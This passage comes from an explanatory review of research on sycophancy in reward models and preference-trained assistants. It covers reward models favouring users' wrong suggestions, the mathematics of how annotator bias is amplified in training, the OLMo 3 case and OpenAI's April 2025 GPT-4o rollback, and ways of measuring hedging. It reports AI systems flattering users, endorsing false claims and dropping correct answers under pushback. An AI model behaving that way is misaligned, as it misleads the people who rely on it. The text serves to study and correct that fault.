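These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The other prompts still matter if an assistant trains on the scores, because on those prompts confirming a mistake scores higher than correcting it. Shapira and colleagues tested this by keeping the highest-scoring of several answers, which made sycophancy more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on the others. However, the tilt gives only the direction of this pressure. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*,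 found that three families of open models were about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end.

It is harder to tell how much of the 30% to 40% comes from a preference for agreement. Suppose a reward model always ranks the correction first on the 30% of questions it can answer and ranks at random on the other 70%. It would show a positive tilt on 35% of prompts without giving the user's opinion any weight. The study doesn't remove questions that the reward model would get wrong anyway, so gaps in its knowledge could explain much of the result. The percentage also counts small and large positive tilts equally.

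Averaging 64 answers on each side cancels out accidental differences in wording but not systematic ones. Answers written under instructions not to acknowledge any error are likely to sound confident and encouraging, and a reward model that favours this tone would score them higher whatever they claimed. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not control for length or sentiment. They also describe sorting the answers by the instruction that produced them, not by what each answer claimed. A model that doesn't know the answer may follow an instruction to correct the user by replacing one mistake with another.

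A smaller question is whether every biased prompt contains a misleading belief, as the paper says. In one of its listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the count included those prompts, some of the positive tilt was warranted agreement. A few questions have no factual answer, such as one about the assistant's favourite colour, where the user suggests blue.

### Questions the reward model can answer

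To control for ignorance, Fein and colleagues first scored every option for a multiple-choice question without any suggestion from the user, and kept the question only if the reward model gave the correct option the highest reward. If a reward model can't answer a question, giving weight to the user's suggestion may be reasonable, because the user could have information that the model lacks. But if it can, favoring a wrong answer because the user suggested it is hard to defend.

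They then added "I think the answer is" and an option to the question, and recorded how often the reward model favoured that option. Each reply was "The answer is" followed by an option, so the replies differed only in the option. This removes most of the difference in style that complicates the other test. The questions came from four sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

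The five reward models were DeBERTa, the oldest, and four that were near the top of a public leaderboard. Three of those four belong to the Skywork family and share a training procedure, but started from different language models. The second and third columns below cover all four question sets together.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion | Wrong suggestion, lowest and highest of the four sets |
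|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 19.5% and 36.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 11.7% and 51.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 33.6% and 59.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 26.5% and 75.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 55.3% and 86.9% |

The ideal figures are 0% in the second column and 100% in the third. (According to the paper's text, every model agrees with wrong suggestions more than 24% of the time, but the lowest figure in its table is 23.7%.) Each pooled figure has an uncertainty below one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the differences between models.

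The table shows why a test needs right suggestions as well as wrong ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the best score in the third column, but it also agrees with the user on most of the wrong suggestions. When it had ranked a wrong answer first and the user suggested the right one, it switched to the user's answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 35% to 57% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. AllenAI-Llama-8B therefore responds strongly to what the user says, whether or not it is true. Skywork-Qwen-8B distinguishes right from wrong suggestions better, with a gap of 72 points between them, against 41 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

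Reward models that are better overall aren't necessarily better at resisting wrong suggestions either. On RewardBench 2, the benchmark behind the leaderboard, AllenAI-Llama-8B picks the better answer 79.8% of the time and the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B 69.8% of the time, yet the smaller model agrees with wrong suggestions less often. Size seems to help within the Skywork family, where going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a Qwen base cuts the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions from 43.1% to 23.7%. Shapira and colleagues found no such improvement from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, but their three reward models also differed in training data and architecture.

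The filter for known questions also passes questions that a reward model gets right by luck. With four options, a model that scores them at random will still rank the correct one first a quarter of the time. A model that can answer a fifth of the questions and guesses on the rest will pass the filter on 40% of them, half of those by luck. DeBERTa is the model most likely to be affected. In a separate test by Fein and colleagues, it picked a correct worked solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Its highest rate of agreement with wrong suggestions, 86.9%, is on questions from the same source. Much of that agreement may occur because DeBERTa can't identify the correct answer and favors the only one in the prompt.

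In the third column, Skywork-Llama-8B agrees with a user who suggests the right answer only 89.3% of the time. The filter keeps only questions on which the model already ranks that answer first, so the suggestion should change nothing. On about a tenth of the questions, a correct suggestion made the model favour a wrong answer, which is the opposite of sycophancy. The extra sentence seems to disturb the scores in a way unrelated to agreement, and the same disturbance may account for some of the agreement with wrong suggestions. One could measure it by adding a sentence with no opinion in it, such as "I read this question in a magazine", and counting how often the top-ranked answer changes.

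Even so, ignorance and disturbance can't easily explain the whole effect in the better models. Skywork-Qwen-8B stops favoring the right answer on about 4% of questions when the user suggests that answer, and on 23.7% when the user suggests a wrong one. The difference, about 20 points, is a reasonable estimate of the wrong suggestion's effect. The difference is also about 20 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, and nearly 58 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

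Fein and colleagues tried to correct the bias by removing a direction associated with agreement from the models' activations, but could not reduce unwarranted agreement without losing warranted agreement or making something else worse.

Both studies tested DeBERTa-v3 models, but agreement scored higher on 30% to 40% of prompts in one and 63.3% in the other, even though the second study had removed questions that its model got wrong. The form of the answers may explain the difference. A one-line reply contains little for a reward model to score except the option itself and whether it repeats the user's words. An answer with an explanation also contains an argument, and a reward model may recognise a good argument even when it could not have produced the answer unaided. If so, tests with bare answers overstate the problem for assistants that explain themselves, while tests with longer answers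 are more realistic but let style affect the result.

### Pleasing the user or trusting the prompt

A reward model may favour a suggested answer because annotators prefer responses that agree with the user, or because it gives too much weight to any claim in the prompt. Research on chat models makes the second explanation plausible. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that chat models also revise their answers towards positions attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources presented as more reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models chose the outside source's answer more often.

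If reward models behave the same way, these tests partly measure misplaced trust in the prompt, which changing how raters respond to users would not remove. The obvious experiment would keep the wrong answer and change who suggests it, with "I think the answer is yes" in one version and "An old textbook gives the answer as yes" in another. Fein and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues attributed the suggestions only to the user, so their results fit both explanations.

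### Flattery and comfort

The tests above rely on quiz questions, which have checkable answers but are poorly suited to detecting flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on moral reasoning, compared with 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. These rates are for chat models, not reward models, but they suggest that a reward model could do fairly well on the tests above and still favour praise on the topics where people most often receive it.

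The three reward-model studies also leave emotional validation untested. None tests whether a reward model would score a reply that endorses the tenant's fake reviews above one that sympathises with him and advises against them. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a suggested answer does not cover the full range of sycophancy. The gap matters because, in the Chatbot Arena preference data, the largest agreeability margin was for invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

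A test of flattery doesn't always need a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and sometimes added that the user had written, liked or disliked the text. Feedback on the same text was more positive when the user had written or liked it, and more negative when he disliked it. To adapt this for a reward model, researchers could write two comments on a poem that make the same criticisms but differ in how much they praise it, then score both for a user who says he wrote the poem and for one who says he didn't. If the more admiring comment gains on the other when the user is the author, his feelings are affecting the reward model's scores, and researchers can detect this without judging the poem's quality. The criticisms should be the same because some of the gain would otherwise be ordinary tact.

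## How does a bias in the labels become sycophancy in the trained model?

A preference for agreement in the labels becomes sycophancy if a reward model learns to score agreeing answers higher and training then makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira and colleagues, who found a positive reward tilt on 30% to 40% of prompts, worked out mathematically when each step occurs. They explain how a mild preference among annotators can make an assistant strongly sycophantic, and why it sometimes doesn't.

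### From labels to rewards

When a user is wrong, some possible answers agree with him and others correct him. Comparing two answers of the same kind shows which one annotators prefer, but not whether they prefer agreement to correction. Only pairs with one answer of each kind can tilt the reward towards agreement or correction.

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds of the choice, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance that annotators pick one answer divided by the chance that they pick the other. If they pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and a reward model that fits their choices scores that answer 0.41 higher. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over the mixed pairs for a prompt x:

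B(x) = mean of ln[ P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred) ]

They call this the mixed-pair bias statistic. If some set of rewards can exactly reproduce the annotators' choices on a prompt, the reward tilt on that prompt equals B.

The simpler method of counting how often agreeing answers win can give the wrong direction for the effect. In this invented example, annotators mildly prefer most of the agreeing answers but almost never pick a few absurd ones.

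| Share of mixed pairs | Agreeing answer preferred | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | 54% | −0.09 |

Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons but earn a slightly lower reward on average. An answer preferred 60% of the time gets a reward only 0.41 higher than the other answer's, while one preferred 99% of the time gets a reward 4.6 higher, so a few lopsided losses outweigh many narrow wins in the average.

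The agreeability margin from the Meta audit counts wins, so it is more like the 54% than the −0.09. A dataset with a positive margin could therefore produce a reward model with a negative tilt. Computing B from a dataset would require each pair's win probability, which a single vote per pair doesn't provide.

Annotators' choices may also fit no set of rewards at all. They might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the reward model has to compromise. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting rewards have a tilt of about −0.07. They also proved a limit on the damage:

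tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting win probabilities on mixed pairs, and δ is the smallest distance from any of those probabilities to 0 or 1. If the probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, any B above 0.22 guarantees a positive tilt. B reaches 0.22 if annotators choose the agreeing response about 55.5% of the time on every mixed pair, so a fairly small preference is enough if the reward model fits well.

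### From rewards to answers

Developers usually train an assistant to earn high rewards while charging it for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the ideal solution to this problem, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

π₀ is the starting model, β measures how hard training pushes towards reward, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The change in the rate of agreement is then

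P_β(agree) − P₀(agree) = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average value of e^(βr). If β is small, the change is roughly β · Cov(A, r), which has the same sign as the reward tilt.

Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the mistaken user, and that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5β). The first row below shows the result. The second row repeats the calculation for a starting model that rarely agrees with the user. The third uses the lopsided pairs from the previous table and assumes that all corrections score the same.

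| Invented case | Reward tilt | Agreement at the start | At β = 1 | At β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement always scores 0.5 higher | +0.50 | 20% | 29% | 65% |
| The same, with a more confident model | +0.50 | 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| Many narrow wins, a few crushing defeats | −0.09 | 20% | 25% | 53% |

A constant reward advantage of 0.5 for agreeing answers corresponds to annotators choosing them 62% of the time. At β = 4, the assistant agrees with the user in 65% of its answers, up from 20%, although the annotators' preference hasn't changed.

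Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident of the right answer, because the change in agreement is proportional to the share of answers that agree with the user times the share that correct the user. The second row supports this for weak training, where agreement rises by only 0.6 points, but stronger training still makes agreement about seven times as common.

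The third row shows a weakness of the mixed-pair statistic. Agreement increases although the tilt is negative, because training discards the few very low-scoring answers and favours the many that score slightly above the corrections. In this example, agreement falls only when β is below about 0.1. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that extreme rewards can reverse the direction as β grows, and they give the opposite example, in which a few corrections with very high rewards overcome a positive tilt. The sign of B is therefore reliable only when β is small. At larger β, the best-scoring answers in each group matter more than the average.

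### Testing the direction with best-of-N

Researchers can apply pressure towards reward without training anything by using best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for this as well:

P_N(agree) − P₀(agree) = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking of the rewards matters. If agreeing answers always outrank corrections, whether by 0.5 or by 0.01, a model that agrees 20% of the time will agree 59% of the time under best-of-4. Real rewards also vary with length, clarity and much else, which weakens the effect.

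To test the prediction, they sorted prompts by the sign of the reward tilt, which they had measured on answers written under instructions to agree or to correct. For each prompt, they then drew N answers from a separate Llama 3 model, which had been trained on example answers but not on preferences, and used the same reward model to pick the best one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt.

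This result wasn't mathematically guaranteed, because the tilt and the selection came from different sets of answers. The result also makes it less likely that the tilt only reflected the tone of the instructed answers, since such a tilt would have been a poor predictor for answers written without those instructions. But it doesn't distinguish the effect of the user's opinion from that of gaps in the reward model's knowledge.

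The test also does not show that sycophancy rises overall, which depends on how increases on some prompts compare with decreases on others. Shapira and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version without that training, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that some forms of sycophancy grew as they optimised harder against Claude 2's preference model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an increase when the reward came from a judge whose written criteria favoured validation or deference.

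### A penalty on agreement

If a reward model favours agreement, developers can subtract something from the reward of agreeing answers when the user is wrong:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

Shapira and colleagues asked how large the penalty λ has to be to stop training from making the assistant more sycophantic than it was at the start. Their answer is

λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀) }

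where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over corrections. When agreement always scores 0.5 higher, λ is 0.5 and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. In the lopsided example, λ is 0.30 at β = 1, even though the average tilt is negative, so measuring the tilt and subtracting it would not be enough.

They proved that this penalty gives the smallest possible departure from ordinary training in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It lowers the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so the assistant keeps what training taught it about which agreeing answers are better and which corrections are better. The penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, so an assistant that agreed with mistaken users half the time before training would still do so afterwards.

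A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose one penalty for all prompts with a false claim. They didn't train an assistant with it, but they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) as evidence that such penalties work. Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted that measure from the reward, which reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models.

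The difficult part of applying the penalty is detecting when an answer endorses the user's claim, because users often imply their views instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out. The penalty also requires establishing that the claim is false, or the assistant will learn to withhold agreement from users who are right as well.

Training amplifies a detector's mistakes by shifting the assistant towards the kind of agreement that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, and agreement scores 0.5 higher as before. With λ = 0.5 and β = 4, agreement rises from 20% to 29% instead of staying level, and the missed answers grow from 10% to 45% of all agreeing answers.

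*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports something similar in practice. Its test has a model rate the same text after the user says he likes it and after he says he dislikes it, then measures the gap between the ratings. Raising the penalty on sycophancy reduced the gap substantially in three models, including on types of text left out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. If the grader gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, the penalty favours that answer, however large the penalty is.

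### Where the idealised account falls short

The mathematics assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scoring function, and training that reaches the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues say that real systems only approximate these conditions, and that the effects could differ from those predicted if the policy exploits errors in the reward.

A more basic simplification is that the argument treats each prompt separately, so annotators' choices on one prompt have no effect on another. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so behavior it learns on some prompts can carry over to situations its training data never included.

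*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of label bias becoming sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open model with published training data. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers asked factual questions, challenged the correct answers with lines such as "That's wrong! Try again", and counted how often the assistant switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

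When exactly one answer in a preference pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. By the reasoning about mixed pairs, training on these pairs should have pushed the model towards correcting users.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training only on these pairs produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. OLMo 3 seems to have learned to resemble the large model in general, including its tendency to give way, although only 11 examples in the whole dataset involved a user making a factual correction. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half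 of the increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers contributed much of it.

This is a different route from labels to sycophancy, and a rater checking the pairs one by one would have found nothing wrong. However, Blank and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and only one behaviour, abandoning a correct answer under pressure.

Other tests suggest that preference training often adds little sycophancy. In the three open model families that Yang and colleagues tested, it raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had acquired most of their sycophancy by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers.

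The two studies disagree about OLMo 3. On a similar test of giving way to challenges, Yang and colleagues measured 60.5% before DPO and 63.8% after it, a much smaller increase than the one from 12% to 32%. They used mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues used general-knowledge questions that every model in their study could answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such disagreements. The number of changed answers depends on both how far a challenge moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer, and training after the first stage alters the firmness far more. For example, a challenge that lowers confidence in the right answer by ten points may change the answer of a model that started at 55% but not of one that started at 90%.

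Yang and colleagues qualify their conclusion by noting that much of the supervised fine-tuning data consists of answers written by leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears at this earlier stage may therefore be a bias from other companies' preference data, passed on through those answers.

### Rating answers to one's own questions

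Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and assistants become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also judge the answers. An annotator who wrote the prompt shares any mistake in it and tends to choose the answer that matches their own belief. Another annotator is less likely to share the mistake.

Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, and the audit of preference data gives it mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, strongly favoured the more validating answer when a moral claim was invalid, but across all claims they chose it no more often than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers did.

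### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT collect ratings of this kind, because users rate answers to their own prompts. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

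OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

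Giving more weight to a biased feedback signal could make a model more sycophantic even if the signal itself doesn't change. When developers mix reward signals, the tilt of the mixture is the weighted average of the separate tilts. Suppose the primary signal has a tilt of −0.4 and the user-feedback signal a tilt of +0.6. The mixture has a tilt of −0.2 with 80% of the weight on the primary signal, and +0.1 with equal weights. If the model starts by agreeing with mistaken users 20% of the time and the gaps are constant, training at β = 4 lowers that rate to 10% with the first mixture and raises it to 27% with the second.

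These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish any of its own. It described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report the separate effect of each change. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, so while the episode is consistent with the amplification argument, we can't conclude from it that the ratings caused the problem.

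OpenAI was more definite about its checks before release. Its offline tests had generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable user results.

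The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so at least part of its evidence was the same kind of feedback that had just gone into training. If users reward an agreeable answer during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. A test that uses questions with known answers avoids this weakness, because the user's approval doesn't affect the score.

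OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

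## Do annotators and reward models mark down expressions of uncertainty?

Reward models usually score an answer lower when it expresses uncertainty, even when the answer is wrong. The evidence that annotators penalize uncertainty is weaker. In the preference data where researchers have counted hedges, hedged texts lose only slightly more often than they win. The size of either effect depends on what counts as a hedge, which varies between studies.

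### Counting hedges

The simplest method is a word list. For *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) read answers to exam questions from GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, wrote search patterns for the expressions they found, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. After six rounds of revision, the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The list had 105 hedges, which they call weakeners, and 76 strengtheners, which raise the stated confidence of a claim ("definitely", "I'm sure").

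Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, turned a word list into a score. They wanted to know how tentatively four chat models explained their verdicts on personal disputes from Reddit, so they computed

stance = 100 × (confidence markers − uncertainty markers) / words

Words such as "clearly" and "certainly" raise the score, while "perhaps" and "seems" lower it. A text with one "clearly" and one "perhaps" gets the same score as a text with neither. A single hedge lowers the score less in a long text than in a short one.

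Any word list also runs into the problem that the same word can do different jobs. The sentences below are invented.

| Sentence | What a simple list finds | What the wording does |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not certain the wall is visible from orbit." | "certain", a strengthener | Hedges |
| "You can't possibly see it from the Moon." | "possibly", a hedge | Strengthens |
| "I think you should start at Mutianyu." | "I think", a hedge | Softens advice politely |
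| "Visitors may bring a camera." | "may", a hedge | Gives permission |
| "I'm an AI and may make mistakes." | "may", a hedge | Repeats a standard disclaimer |

A negation filter can fix the first two rows. It looks for words such as "not" or "can't" shortly before a marker, then discards the marker or reverses its meaning. Without this filter, a list would make bad mistakes on real answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people trusted answers that opened with "I can confidently say it's" 88% of the time and answers that opened with "I cannot confidently say, maybe it's" 4% of the time.

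A negation filter doesn't help with the other three rows. Deleting "I think" and "may" from the list would miss real hedges such as "I think it's Canberra" and "the wall may be visible from low orbit". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept only markers that worked reliably in their own texts, which is sensible, but their list may not suit other texts. Disclaimers are harder still. "I'm an AI and may make mistakes" does express uncertainty, but if it follows every answer, readers learn nothing from it about any particular one.

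Phrases also differ in strength, and a count that weights every hedge equally hides these differences. When 25 people saw trivia questions and the openings of answers, they chose to rely on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I believe it's" 64% and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84%. Zhou and colleagues put some of the mid-strength phrases into a separate class of "weakened strengtheners", on which participants disagreed widely.

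A language model can instead identify uncertainty markers in context. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used a small Gemini model to extract the marker from each sentence of an answer and standardise its wording. On 300 samples they had labelled by hand, the model found every marker, and 97% of those it reported were genuine. A word list would probably do much worse, but the texts were fairly easy. The models that wrote them were told to answer briefly and to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so polite filler and disclaimers were probably rare. Liu and Cohan also discarded sentences with more than one marker, which might well exclude "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra."

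The remaining method is to have a language-model judge rate a whole answer. Fein and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty a response expressed, as a check on their attempt to correct reward models. A judge can use context and recognise doubt in an answer that contains none of the listed words. But a single number can't show which claim the doubt is about. The correction about the Great Wall, which hedges only the view from low orbit, could get the same rating as the hedge that never answers the question.

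Judges can make finer distinctions if researchers ask for them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people read 100 reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering, and separate real reconsideration from "surface hedging", a distinction that counting words would miss. The two raters agreed 89.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given examples of their labels, agreed with people 85% of the time.

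### Does a model's hedging track its confidence?

If models hedged at random, readers would lose nothing when training removed the hedges. Liu and Cohan tested this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They defined the confidence behind a sentence s by asking the model the same question K more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict it:

confidence(s) = 1 − (contradicting answers / K)

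If a model writes "perhaps it's Canberra" and three of ten further answers name another city, its confidence in that sentence is 0.7. The meaning of "perhaps" for that model on that set of questions is its average confidence across all the sentences where it used the word. A model might use "perhaps" for things it is nearly sure of, but its hedges would still be informative if it did so consistently.

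Within one set of questions, models were fairly consistent. The average confidence behind a marker in one part of a set predicted the confidence of individual sentences in the other part with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set, the error grew for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A researcher who finds that a model's "probably" means 80% on geography questions therefore can't assume that it means 80% on medical ones.

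The order of the markers seemed more stable. For 11 of the 13 models, the rank correlation between question sets was 0.68 or higher, where 1 would mean an identical order. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they left it out, the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it didn't change for one small model. Most models thus distinguish hedging from not hedging much more reliably than "perhaps" from "probably", which is somewhat reassuring for anyone using a crude count.

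Confidence in this sense means consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Zhou and colleagues instead compared the wording of answers with their accuracy. They asked nine models 284 multiple-choice questions using 49 different prompts, most of which asked for an expression of certainty or doubt. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, while guessing would score 25%. The strengtheners were badly overconfident, but the hedges did mark answers that were more likely to be wrong. The models were from 2023 and rarely used either kind of marker unless a prompt asked for one.

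### What annotators choose

To find out why models preferred strengtheners to hedges, Zhou and colleagues examined the training data of one public reward model, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa. The model was trained on four preference datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, a synthetic set of instructions, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They searched the texts for the words on their lists and compared the preferred texts with the rejected ones.

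| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Strengtheners and hedges were both significantly more common in rejected texts, although Zhou and colleagues had expected annotators to favour strengtheners. Annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against hedges but not towards certainty.

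The bias is small, however. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the percentages imply that texts with a hedge such as "maybe" won about 47% of their comparisons, and texts with a strengthener such as "definitely" won 48%. On these figures, annotators disfavored strengtheners almost as much as hedges, and the clearest pattern is a mild preference for texts with neither.

That preference may still be a preference for certainty. In the experiment with trivia questions, people relied on answers with plain openings 86% of the time, nearly as often as on answers with strengtheners (89%). An answer without any marker already sounds confident, so annotators who like confident answers wouldn't need to see "definitely", and counting strengtheners would miss their preference. This fits the regression by Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which an authoritative tone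 was among the better predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. It seems safer to conclude that annotators don't reward strengtheners than that they don't reward confidence.

The hedge counts also appear to contradict the audit by Cheng and colleagues, in which HH-RLHF raters tended to prefer the more indirect answer, but both findings can be true. An answer can be indirect in their sense, by being vague where clear advice was possible, without containing a hedge. For example, "There are many ways to approach this, and it's worth talking to people you trust" expresses no doubt. An annotator could easily prefer that to blunt advice and still mark down "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Canberra". If both findings are true, annotators favor vagueness about what to do but mark down admissions of ignorance.

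Even the small bias is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues tuned their patterns on answers to exam questions, then applied them to summaries and chat, and they warn that the patterns may need adapting for other kinds of text. The comparison also doesn't adjust for quality. If weaker models hedge more, or if some of the rejected texts are refusals that open with "I'm not sure I can", annotators may have been rejecting the answer and not the hedge. Nobody checked whether the hedged texts were right, so the data can't show whether annotators dislike warranted hedges.

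### Plain, strengthened and hedged openings

Zhou and colleagues then used the DeBERTa reward model to score responses to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Each response was only an opening, such as "I think it's", without a capital. They scored 183 question-response pairs using 30 common phrases and compared the rewards with how often people in the trivia experiment relied on each type of phrase.

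| Opening | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| With a hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings means an annotator would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. By the same rule, an annotator would choose a plain opening over a strengthened one 96% of the time, even though people trusted the two about equally. The reward therefore doesn't simply measure how confident an answer sounds.

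This was early evidence that a reward model penalized hedging, but it greatly overstates the penalty. Annotators in the training data chose hedged texts 47% of the time, not 1%. The responses also lack an answer, so a reward model could reasonably treat "I don't know, maybe it's" as a failure to reply.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained with human feedback did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. This fits the idea that training on preferences removes hedges. However, the Llama 2 chat models were also trained on example answers, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

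### Attaching a confidence rating

A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only the stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng and colleagues attached different confidence ratings, from 0 to 10, to possible answers and recorded how a reward model scored them. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a sound reward model should score "Canberra. Confidence: 9" above "Canberra. Confidence: 2", and "Sydney. Confidence: 2" above "Sydney. Confidence: 9". If it scores the 9 higher in both cases, it is rewarding confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

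The versions differ by only a digit, so their length and tone are almost identical, which is an advantage over adding a phrase. But people rarely end a chat message with a numerical rating, so the test doesn't closely resemble what annotators see. Fein and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward models are commonly biased against expressing uncertainty. They used a similar test but replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers regardless of what they meant. Even then, the level a reward model favoured was only loosely related to whether it could pick out the right answer.

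### Wrong but direct

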